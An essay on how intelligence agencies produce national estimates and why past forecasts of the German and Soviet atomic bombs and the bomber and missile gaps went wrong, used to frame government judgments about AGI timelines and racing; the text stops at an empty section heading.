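# Intelligence Estimate Controversies and Government Judgments About AGI Timelines

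## How intelligence estimates are made, and why an AGI date is hard to estimate

Governments regularly ask their intelligence services to judge when a foreign country will obtain a powerful new technology. In the United States, the most formal answer is a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgment that the country's eighteen intelligence agencies write for the president and other senior officials. During the Cold War, these estimates covered Soviet bombers and missiles, and later ones covered the weapons programs of smaller states. A president could now ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, will arrive and whether a rival will have it first.

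An NIE might not give a single date for AGI. One participant in the process, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2008), wrote that estimates "are not predictions of the future" but considered judgments about the likely course of events, sometimes with more than one outcome. NIEs are also limited to foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* distinguishes them from net assessments, which compare American and foreign capabilities directly. Whether a rival will have AGI first is a question for a net assessment. Answering it would require combining the agencies' work on the rival with a judgment about American laboratories, which an NIE does not ordinarily contain.

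### From request to delivery

A senior executive branch official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request an NIE, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts and outside experts that runs the process, can also start one itself. In either case, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, authorizes the work. The NIC's specialist on the subject then writes the terms of reference. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, this document defines the questions, assigns the drafting and sets a schedule, and the agencies comment on it. For AGI, it may be the most important document in the process, because if the agencies don't settle on a definition here, that will cause trouble at every later stage.

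Analysts from several agencies write the first draft. They use agreed words for how likely a judgment is to be true, and a separate label of low, moderate or high confidence for the quality of the evidence. The security news site OODA Loop reprinted the council's account of how it made the 2007 estimate on terrorist threats to the US homeland. Roundtables to settle the terms of reference began in October 2006, and the agencies received a draft the following May. Several days of coordination meetings followed, while officers from the CIA's clandestine service and the FBI checked whether the text used their sources properly. Outside experts also reviewed the draft.

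Seven months from first roundtable to draft is tolerable for a question about a terrorist group or a missile force, but slow for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND researchers counted four leading laboratories releasing major models within 25 days in late 2025. Agencies can work faster, but in the early decades that meant a short paper with most of the argument and evidence cut out.

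During coordination, agencies argue over an estimate's wording. Their chiefs then formally consider the text, and an agency that still disagrees can record a dissent, often as a footnote. Sherman Kent, who ran the council's predecessor from 1953 to 1967, treated dissent as a separate stage. In the contents list of his history of the process (Kent 1975), it comes after final clearance and before post-mortems on gaps in the intelligence and studies of how valid earlier estimates had been. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, also says that one purpose of an estimate is to create a record that later officers can check.

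Some disagreement between agencies is predictable. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, had chaired the NIC and then received its work as a Pentagon official. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), he told a commission on intelligence reform that in perhaps eight cases out of ten the State Department's analysts are more optimistic, the Defense Intelligence Agency's more pessimistic, and the CIA's in between. He attributed this to their jobs rather than to corruption. Diplomats look for hope because they have to try again, and generals want the worst case because they may have to send troops into it. Nye thought the duplication worth paying for. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, however, argues in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), a study of six disputes over intelligence, that agencies often reach consensus by watering down conclusions and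 leaving the rest to footnotes, and that officials can then pick whichever view suits them.

Estimates get shorter again on their way to policymakers. An NIE opens with its key judgments, a brief list of conclusions, and many readers stop there. Nye recalled having about five minutes in the morning for a two-page summary of the day's intelligence. Estimates reached him mainly through meetings of half an hour or an hour, where his staff could press the intelligence officers and ask whether a proposed policy would take them "over a cliff". An AGI date would probably lose important context in this process, because the date fits in a headline but explaining the definition of AGI behind it and the range around it takes a meeting.

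Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee brings together intelligence chiefs and senior officials from the policy departments, and it aims for an agreed text. Rovner describes British intelligence as much more intertwined with policymaking than American intelligence.

### What can be stolen and what can only be judged

Analysts separate a rival's capability (what it can do or build) from its intention (what its leaders want to do). They can estimate capability partly by counting things such as missile silos in satellite photographs, but photographs can't show a decision that a leader hasn't made yet.

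Nye made a related distinction between secrets and mysteries. A secret is something a spy could steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. A mystery is a question that spying cannot answer, because the people being spied on do not know the answer either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year. Gregory Treverton, who managed the production of NIEs as the council's vice chairman, made the same distinction but called secrets "puzzles". In *Risks and Riddles*, published in Smithsonian magazine, he explains that a puzzle has an answer even if nobody on one's own side has found it, while the answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors. Puzzles go unsolved for lack of information, whereas analysts facing a mystery often have too much. They can only frame the mystery, by identifying the factors that matter and asking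 how they have combined before.

The two distinctions overlap, and Rovner notes that scholars usually match puzzles to capabilities and mysteries to intentions. The match is loose, because a leader's signed order to build a bomb is an intention but also a secret that can be stolen, and a capability can become a mystery when the question is about the future. In Nye's example, an analyst in the mid-1990s could estimate, by studying things like facilities and construction times, that Iran would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon with its own resources. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and that time might shrink abruptly if Iran got material or expertise on the black market.

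Estimating an AGI date involves both secrets and mysteries. How many advanced chips a Chinese company owns is a secret, and so is the test score of a model it has not released. Whether the company's next models will reach AGI is a mystery, since its own engineers cannot be sure before they have trained them. Treverton's discussion of oil is a helpful comparison. A single well holds a definite amount of oil, just as a company owns a definite number of chips, but how much oil a country will eventually pump depends on prices and on discoveries nobody has made.

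Where analysts should look depends on the question. Nye warned that agencies tend to overvalue the information they have stolen. They may hold a few good pieces of the jigsaw but lack the picture on the box, which open sources often supply. He guessed that secret material might provide 90 percent of the answer on North Korea and 10 percent on an environmental question. The general possibility of AGI is surely closer to the environmental question, because so much of the relevant research, benchmarking and forecasting is public. Secret material would matter more for judging a rival's unreleased models, as it does for North Korea.

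### How policy bends an estimate

Estimates go beyond the facts because officials have to act before the facts are in. As Nye put it in a passage that appears in AEI's *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*, there is "often enough evidence to indict, rarely enough to convict." The lack of evidence also leaves room for policy preferences to influence estimates. Rovner defines politicization as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect those preferences. Richard Betts, a Columbia political scientist, emphasizes the analysts' role. According to Rovner, Betts's categories range from deliberate corruption, through unconscious slant, to a process that brings biases into the open and makes them compete. Betts does not think all of this is harmful. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) quotes him approving of assessments packaged to "effectively engage policymakers'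 concerns", as long as policy never determines the judgment.

Most people imagine politicization as direct pressure on analysts. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, describes a case in *The Perils of Politicization*. In 1962 the agencies wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which weakened the standing of John McCone, then Director of Central Intelligence, in the Kennedy White House. Some months later, McCone sent back a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic. They revised it, and McCone apologized when events supported the original draft. Pillar thinks such interference is uncommon and often fails, because it is so plainly improper that analysts can resist it. Rovner agrees that proven cases of direct pressure are hard to find, and suspects that leaders more often get their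 way by choosing who runs the agencies.

According to Pillar, policymakers far more often get the judgments they want without asking. Analysts read the newspapers and know which policy the president has publicly committed to and which reports earn compliments. A service that has already annoyed the White House also takes a greater risk by doing so again. Rovner calls the result "intelligence to please". *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal* (Rovner, 2015) describes a milder form, soft politicization, which means toning down an assessment to keep access to the people it is for.

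All of this is difficult to prove from outside. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a senior CIA manager, edited drafts heavily and returned them for more work. His defenders thought he was trying to fix weak arguments, while some analysts believed he approved only hawkish papers. Analysts have leanings too. Warner cites a declassified CIA history of a long dispute over whether North Vietnam was moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Agency economists insisted until 1970 that it was not, and some later admitted that they had not wanted to give the military an excuse to widen the war.

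Officials can use an estimate selectively in public without changing the classified text. They quote the parts that help them, and the agencies, which work for them, have no license to publicly correct them. Rovner's explanation of when leaders do this, and when they press for changes to the estimate itself, seems the most useful for AGI. Leaders can ignore an estimate they dislike, so they need a motive to manipulate it. Rovner finds one where a leader has publicly committed to a disputed policy and faces critics whose support matters, since few things persuade people as well as a secret service's endorsement. In an SMU interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he adds that the result is false confidence, because a hedged judgment doesn't help win an argument. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, so the public commitment already exists.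 To justify spending or lighter regulation, officials could cite an estimate that a rival was close. They could cite one that the rival was far behind as evidence that the policy was working.

The present state of the American system makes the risk of politicization harder to dismiss. In 1992 Congress required by law that intelligence analysis be independent of political considerations, and Treverton, who later chaired the National Intelligence Council, has described regularly reviewing whether its work risked becoming politicized. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, reports that Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, fired the council's top managers after it produced an assessment that undercut the legal basis for deporting Venezuelan migrants. She then moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters. Her office said the purpose was to end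 politicization, but critics saw the reverse. In June 2026 President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director. O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, suggests in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that the choice was a sign the office was taking on a more political function.

The Senate confirmed a permanent successor, Jay Clayton, in late July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). On October 5 Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so the official who authorizes NIEs now also leads AI policy. An AGI estimate would be easier to believe if the two roles were more separate, though the overlap is not evidence of a slanted estimate. Warner gives an extreme precedent from a very different system. In 1979 Yuri Andropov headed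 the KGB while sitting on the Politburo, and the KGB's intelligence on Afghanistan matched his own desire to intervene.

### What an AGI date adds

Analysts who estimated when a country would get the atomic bomb knew what event they were predicting, and after 1945 so did everyone else. There is no agreed event that would mark the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues mostly use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also list definitions that require systems to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, automate nearly all AI research, or cause economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

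The choice of definition moves the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labor it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates differ even when the definition is fixed, including between people in the same organization looking at the same data. A spread of probabilities over years is therefore a better estimate than a single year.

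"Arrival" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy or national power. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, though software spreads much faster. A rival could therefore develop AGI second but be the first to use it widely in its army or factories. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

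Even once AGI is defined, the president's question contains three others: whether anyone could build AGI by a given year, how close a named rival is, and whether that rival is trying to build it. The first is largely a mystery, and the evidence on it comes largely from open sources. Answering the second mostly means finding secrets about chips, staff and unreleased models. The third is about intention, which is part secret (has the leadership approved and funded a push for AGI?) and part mystery (will the push persist?). RAND's study covers the first question and expressly leaves out the comparison of countries.

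A single probability for an AGI date can conceal why an analyst is uncertain. Suppose an analyst wants the probability that a rival has AGI by 2035. It is the product of the chance that AGI is possible by then, the chance that the rival is seriously trying to build it if it is possible, and the chance that the rival succeeds in time given both. If an analyst put these at 50, 80 and 50 percent, to use invented figures, the result would be 20 percent. A second analyst might put them at 90, 25 and 90 percent and also arrive at about 20 percent. Their key judgments would match even though they disagreed on all three numbers. The first should look for evidence on the rival's technical progress, and the second for evidence on what its leaders have decided.

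Separating the questions can also help, because a government may be able to say with some confidence who is ahead even if it cannot say when AGI will arrive. If the leading country reaches AGI at some unknown date between 2028 and 2060, and its rival follows six months to two years later, the date is very uncertain but the order is not, because the order depends only on the gap. Confidence in the order is lower if AGI is further away, since a rival one year behind has plenty of time to overtake the leader in thirty years.

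Since Hiroshima, intelligence estimators have known that nuclear weapons are possible. During the Second World War, Allied officials who worried about a German bomb had to judge whether such a weapon would work at all, how far German physicists had got, and whether Germany was seriously trying to build one.

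## The German and Soviet atomic bombs, 1939–1949

By 1942, American scientists were fairly sure that an atomic bomb would work, and they believed that Germany was ahead in building one. Their guesses at the German lead ranged from six months to two years, according to *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence (Houghton, 2013). The fear was reasonable because German scientists had discovered fission, the splitting of the atom that releases a bomb's energy, and Germany had the laboratories and industry to follow it up. Nobody doubted that Hitler would want the weapon. But the Americans knew almost nothing about what Germany was doing, so they judged its program by what it could do and overestimated it. A few years later, they underestimated the Soviet program.

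### The race with Germany

In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic program. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022), which relies mainly on two histories of the period, Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the raw materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Small-scale research continued.

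The Americans took about two and a half years to find this out. Scientists first tried to follow German work through their own contacts and learned little. In the summer of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over atomic intelligence. His field team of intelligence officers and scientists, code-named Alsos, followed the Allied armies through Italy and then France. Some of what it found was alarming. In September 1944 an official of a Belgian mining company told the team that Germany had taken more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium since 1940. Before the war, it had bought less than a ton a month.

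The Allies learned how far the German bomb project had progressed after they captured Strasbourg in late November 1944. The Alsos team found six German scientists disguised as medical staff in a hospital. The scientists revealed nothing under questioning, but they had left their papers behind. From ordinary letters between colleagues, neither secret nor coded, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, worked out that the Germans had not separated a useful quantity of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. As late as August 1944 they were still in the early stages of building a reactor, whereas a team in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were "about as far as we were in 1940".

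Most of the signs visible from a distance made Germany's atomic work look more advanced than it was. Germany had the uranium and the physicists, the army was involved, and according to the Strasbourg papers the leadership had given the work a high priority. Yet Goudsmit found it "still on an academic scale". Official priority was a poor guide to progress because Germany had not provided the factories and money to match.

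The discovery removed the reason many scientists had given for joining the Manhattan Project, but the project continued. Belfield, citing the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, reports that only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned after learning there was no German program to deter. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling colleagues why. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Groves was already thinking about the Soviet Union. He kept Alsos in Europe to seize German scientists and uranium before Soviet troops could, and had American forces destroy some of what the mission could not reach. Belfield adds that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

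### The estimates of a Soviet bomb

After the war the United States broke up the organization that had correctly judged the German bomb program and spread its remaining staff over several agencies. Estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb then came from the new CIA and, from late 1947, a joint committee that the CIA chaired. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the predicted dates from the first estimate to the summer of 1949, and Houghton adds the last one.

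| Estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | no single date (range 1950–1953) |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Steury points out that the estimates had become more precise and less accurate. Several agencies shared the mistake. President Truman received the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) with a note that the State, Army and Air Force intelligence agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission had concurred. The estimate called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible" but gave no probability.

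Analysts meant the earliest date to be cautious. A State Department cover note on the July 1949 estimate explained that military planners wanted to be safe, so the drafters assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. The Soviet test still came about ten months before that date.

The Air Force detected the Soviet test with a system that did not depend on the estimates. Since the spring of 1949, aircraft had routinely carried filters to catch radioactive debris from an atomic explosion. According to Burr (2009), a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces on September 3. This was the system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had natural causes. Six days later, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent the White House the CIA's *Report of Surveillance* (1949). It listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible explanation, but also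 included a volcano, an accident at a Soviet plant and stray gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford. By September 14, according to Houghton, 95 percent of the experts analyzing the data were convinced that it was a bomb.

On September 20, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, a CIA office issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr blames the office's detachment from scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also have played a part, since Hillenkoetter had noted that his report on the air samples was going to very few people. The CIA corrected the error in its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), dated October 25. Hillenkoetter had already told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest possible date, but the most probable date was wrong by almost four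 years.

### Why the dates were wrong

The analysts' most damaging assumption, based on prewar geological surveys, was that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. Britain and the United States, meanwhile, were buying up the rest of the world's supply. But a country can use low-grade ore, with a uranium content of 1 or 2 percent, if it is willing to process enough of it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

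The analysts did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow. Steury reports that the monthly shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. In June 1947 analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they thought the Soviets did not have enough uranium to supply them, and concluded that the program was going badly. They should have questioned their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves instead, because the surveys were old and incomplete and the calcium was a recent observation.

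In the same June 1947 report, analysts estimated Soviet progress from American experience. They assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would move at the American pace from there. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit. But the Soviets could move faster than the Americans had, since they already knew that a bomb would work and which routes had succeeded.

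The analysts relied on such reasoning partly because they had little other evidence. The Soviet secret police ran the program behind tight security, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. The agencies made the shortage of evidence worse. After the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that other agencies would not accept the CIA's coordinating role and that the CIA's own clandestine branch withheld useful material from his analysts. Of about 80 estimates that the CIA's main analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

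The analysts also did not know about the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos on the implosion method required for a plutonium bomb, confessed early in 1950 to passing secrets to the Soviet Union. His case led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold, and then to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Yet Steury notes that in July 1950 CIA analysts still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the project.

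Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, it explains at most about half of the error, because without spies they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still about two or three years before the most probable date. Houghton also stresses that stolen secrets could not replace capable scientists or an industrial base. Many Americans thought of the Soviet Union as backward. The physicist Herbert York recalled a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle an atomic bomb into an American city in a suitcase because they had not yet invented the suitcase. Many Americans preferred to credit spies or captured German scientists for the Soviet bomb because either explanation let them keep that view.

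The German case also misled American officials about the Soviet program. Groves reasoned that if German industry could not support a bomb, Soviet industry would need decades to build one. Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, argued that dictatorship had crippled German science and would cripple Soviet science too. Both treated Germany as having tried hard and failed, although it had never tried to build a bomb on an industrial scale.

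### Groves and the scientists

Groves told Congress at the end of the war that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb. In November 1945 he added that if he was wrong, it might take them forty or fifty. He knew how much industry the American bomb had required, and he had asked the companies that supplied it. Houghton describes a meeting on June 1, 1945, at which their executives estimated how long the Soviets would take to copy each plant. They estimated at least ten years for the gas diffusion plant, which separated uranium. For Hanford, which made plutonium, they estimated four or five years if the Soviets had the basic plans. Houghton writes that Groves came away more confident that the bomb would take over a decade. But a country needs only one route to a bomb, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the shorter estimate was the one that mattered.

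Many atomic scientists gave much shorter forecasts. A committee under the physicist James Franck told the Secretary of War in June 1945 that the Soviets would need three or four years at most to build a bomb. In September, 300 scientists at Los Alamos warned against using the American experience as a guide, because Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was feasible. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate in November that the Soviets would need about three years.

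The scientists reasoned better than Groves. They knew Soviet physicists personally, and in 1945 they had identified the mistake that CIA analysts would make two years later. But they were also lucky, because they did not know about Fuchs, and without him the Soviets would probably have missed Franck's deadline. In December 1949, after the Soviet test, Goudsmit still wrote that the Soviets had built their bomb "without any help from us".

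Both sides also had policies to defend. Many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, which would be more urgent if the American monopoly was about to end. Officials who wanted to keep the monopoly had a motive to believe it would last. Truman therefore could not have settled the matter by looking for the disinterested side, but he could have asked Groves why he had not based his date on the shortest of the executives' estimates.

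### Does the German case warn against racing?

Belfield uses the German case to warn that well-meaning experts may become convinced that a rival, most likely China, could get AGI first, and may call for a sprint costing perhaps $84 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. If the rival is not sprinting, the main effect would be to hasten a dangerous technology. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and advises being "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before starting a sprint in response. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

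Belfield's test looks too strict for the case that inspired it. No American could have been highly confident about the German program in 1942. If the United States had waited for proof and Hitler had decided differently that June, Germany might have got the bomb first. Readers of the essay made a similar objection, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to join. His argument is much stronger for the end of 1944, when the evidence was available but almost nobody acted on it. A government that starts a sprint out of fear of a rival should therefore first decide what evidence would make it stop. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants the leaders of any government AGI project to keep the option of abandoning the race.

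The Soviet case is harder to fit with Belfield's argument, and the essay mentions it only briefly. Another reader objected that such cases had not affected the essay's conclusions. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale, not a claim about which error is more common. Two cases cannot settle which is more common either. But from 1945 to 1949 most American officials assumed that they had no close rival, on evidence as thin as the earlier evidence for a German bomb. Their mistake had serious consequences. Burr writes that the 1949 Soviet test helped to prompt NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending, and emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

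The Allies were right that an atomic bomb was possible but wrong that Hitler was seriously trying to build one. Few doubted that Stalin was trying, but estimates of how quickly he could succeed were wrong. An AGI estimate could also be wrong about either effort or speed, and evidence that corrects one error may not correct the other.

The shock of the 1949 Soviet test also led some analysts to overestimate Soviet capabilities. Less than two weeks after Truman announced the test, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return home. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

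## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies forecast a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, planes with the range to attack the United States. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as refueling tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA. In December 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the middle of 1961, but they had only four. Politicians and journalists warned of a "bomber gap" and later a "missile gap", although the United States had more of both weapons throughout.

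### Counting bombers from a factory floor

American air attachés in Moscow first saw the Soviet Bison bomber in 1954. At the Aviation Day display on July 13, 1955, they counted ten Bisons flying past, then nine, then another nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets would show about half of what they had, so it estimated that they had roughly twice the 28 planes counted. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* notes that analysts later attributed the mistake to a Soviet deception. Some suspected that the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it.

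The display mattered because it seemed to support a calculation that analysts were already making. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructs it in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. One Moscow factory built all the Bisons. Analysts knew its size from German wartime photographs, and the attachés reported any extensions. Analysts used the floor space to work out how many bombers an efficient factory could produce. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that output would rise along the "learning curve" of American aircraft companies, and that the Soviets would open another plant once this one reached its peak. They projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

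American targeting studies also suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their supposed targets. Both figures depended on American assumptions, so they were less independent than they looked. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror imaging, assuming that a rival thinks and plans as one's own side does. The United States relied on long-range bombers, so analysts expected the Soviets to do the same. Garthoff reports that the agencies also underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force between 1954 and 1957. The Soviets were building many bombers, but most could not reach America.

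CIA economists under Edward Proctor were the first to challenge the estimate. The armed services were responsible for military intelligence, but the economists had permission to study Soviet defense spending, and they knew how to read factory markings. In photographs of Bisons they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory made the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. That halved the estimate of output and undermined the assumptions about shifts and learning curves. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

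Photographs from the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, then strongly supported the economists. U-2s made eight flights over the Soviet bloc between June 20 and July 10, 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that there were almost 100 Bisons.

Even so, the forecasts took two years to come down. In about mid-1957 a CIA memorandum, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, put 35 to 45 Bisons in operational units, compared with the roughly 90 projected in the 1956 estimate. The 1957 estimate still allowed for 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, and the agencies did not cut this to 100 to 150 until 1958, according to a White House comparison, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. Kaplan thinks they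 gave up the bomber forecast when they did because Soviet missiles gave them another threat to replace it. In his account, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

### Sputnik, the Gaither report and Khrushchev's boasts

Before 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, a forecast Garthoff considers close to correct. The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test on August 26, 1957, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. By December the agencies had moved the expected date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959 (CIA, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, 1957). In the December estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they described the Soviet effort as perhaps already on a "crash" basis. They defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and admitted that the definition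 was arbitrary.

On November 7, between Sputnik and that estimate, a committee set up under Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on American defenses. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staff member, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Eisenhower had wanted advice on early warning and protecting civilians. The committee also warned that a Soviet missile attack could destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The report soon leaked, and The Washington Post ran the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". For such an attack, the Soviets would need only enough missiles to hit SAC's bases, even if the United States had more. But the warning depended on forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, and Kaplan says the committee members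 had no way of knowing how weak the evidence for those forecasts was.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears of a missile gap. He bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

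The forecasts changed as follows. The figures are for missiles on launchers, except in the first row, which counts missiles deployed.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960, joint | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
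| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, joint | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, joint | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

### How "could" became "would"

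The 1957 figure of 500 missiles was the number the Soviets could have if they put enough effort into building them, but senators and journalists came to treat it as a forecast. They then compared it with American plans, which in late 1957 were for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Thielmann calls this an "apples and oranges" comparison, because it set the most the Soviets could build against the number the United States planned to build.

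In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones showed what the Soviets would probably do. Many senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing that month, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, answered that the CIA had more evidence about Soviet plans, not just a new method.

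Dulles was partly right, but the new method still relied on guesses about intentions. In the February 1960 estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, analysts calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging SAC's bases. There was no sign of the crash program this would take, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted a smaller but still substantial force, and settled on 140 to 200. According to a CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection, the low figure corresponded to the output of one factory and the high figure to two. The analysts had stopped estimating the most the Soviets could build and were instead estimating what an American planner might want in the Soviets' place, but factory capacity still set the range.

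The agencies conceded part of the problem six months later, writing in the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that small changes in assumptions altered the calculated Soviet requirement too much for it to be a reliable guide. They offered three "illustrative" programs instead, and each agency either chose one or placed the Soviet effort between two of them.

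None of the three was close to what the Soviets were doing. Their first ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, used fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long, and needed an enormous launch site. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7. American analysts took continued SS-6 tests as the best evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely. Meanwhile, the Soviets were building shorter-range missiles in large numbers. By September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most of them within range of Western Europe. As with the bombers, analysts had expected the Soviets to concentrate on weapons that could reach the United States.

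### Evidence that wasn't there

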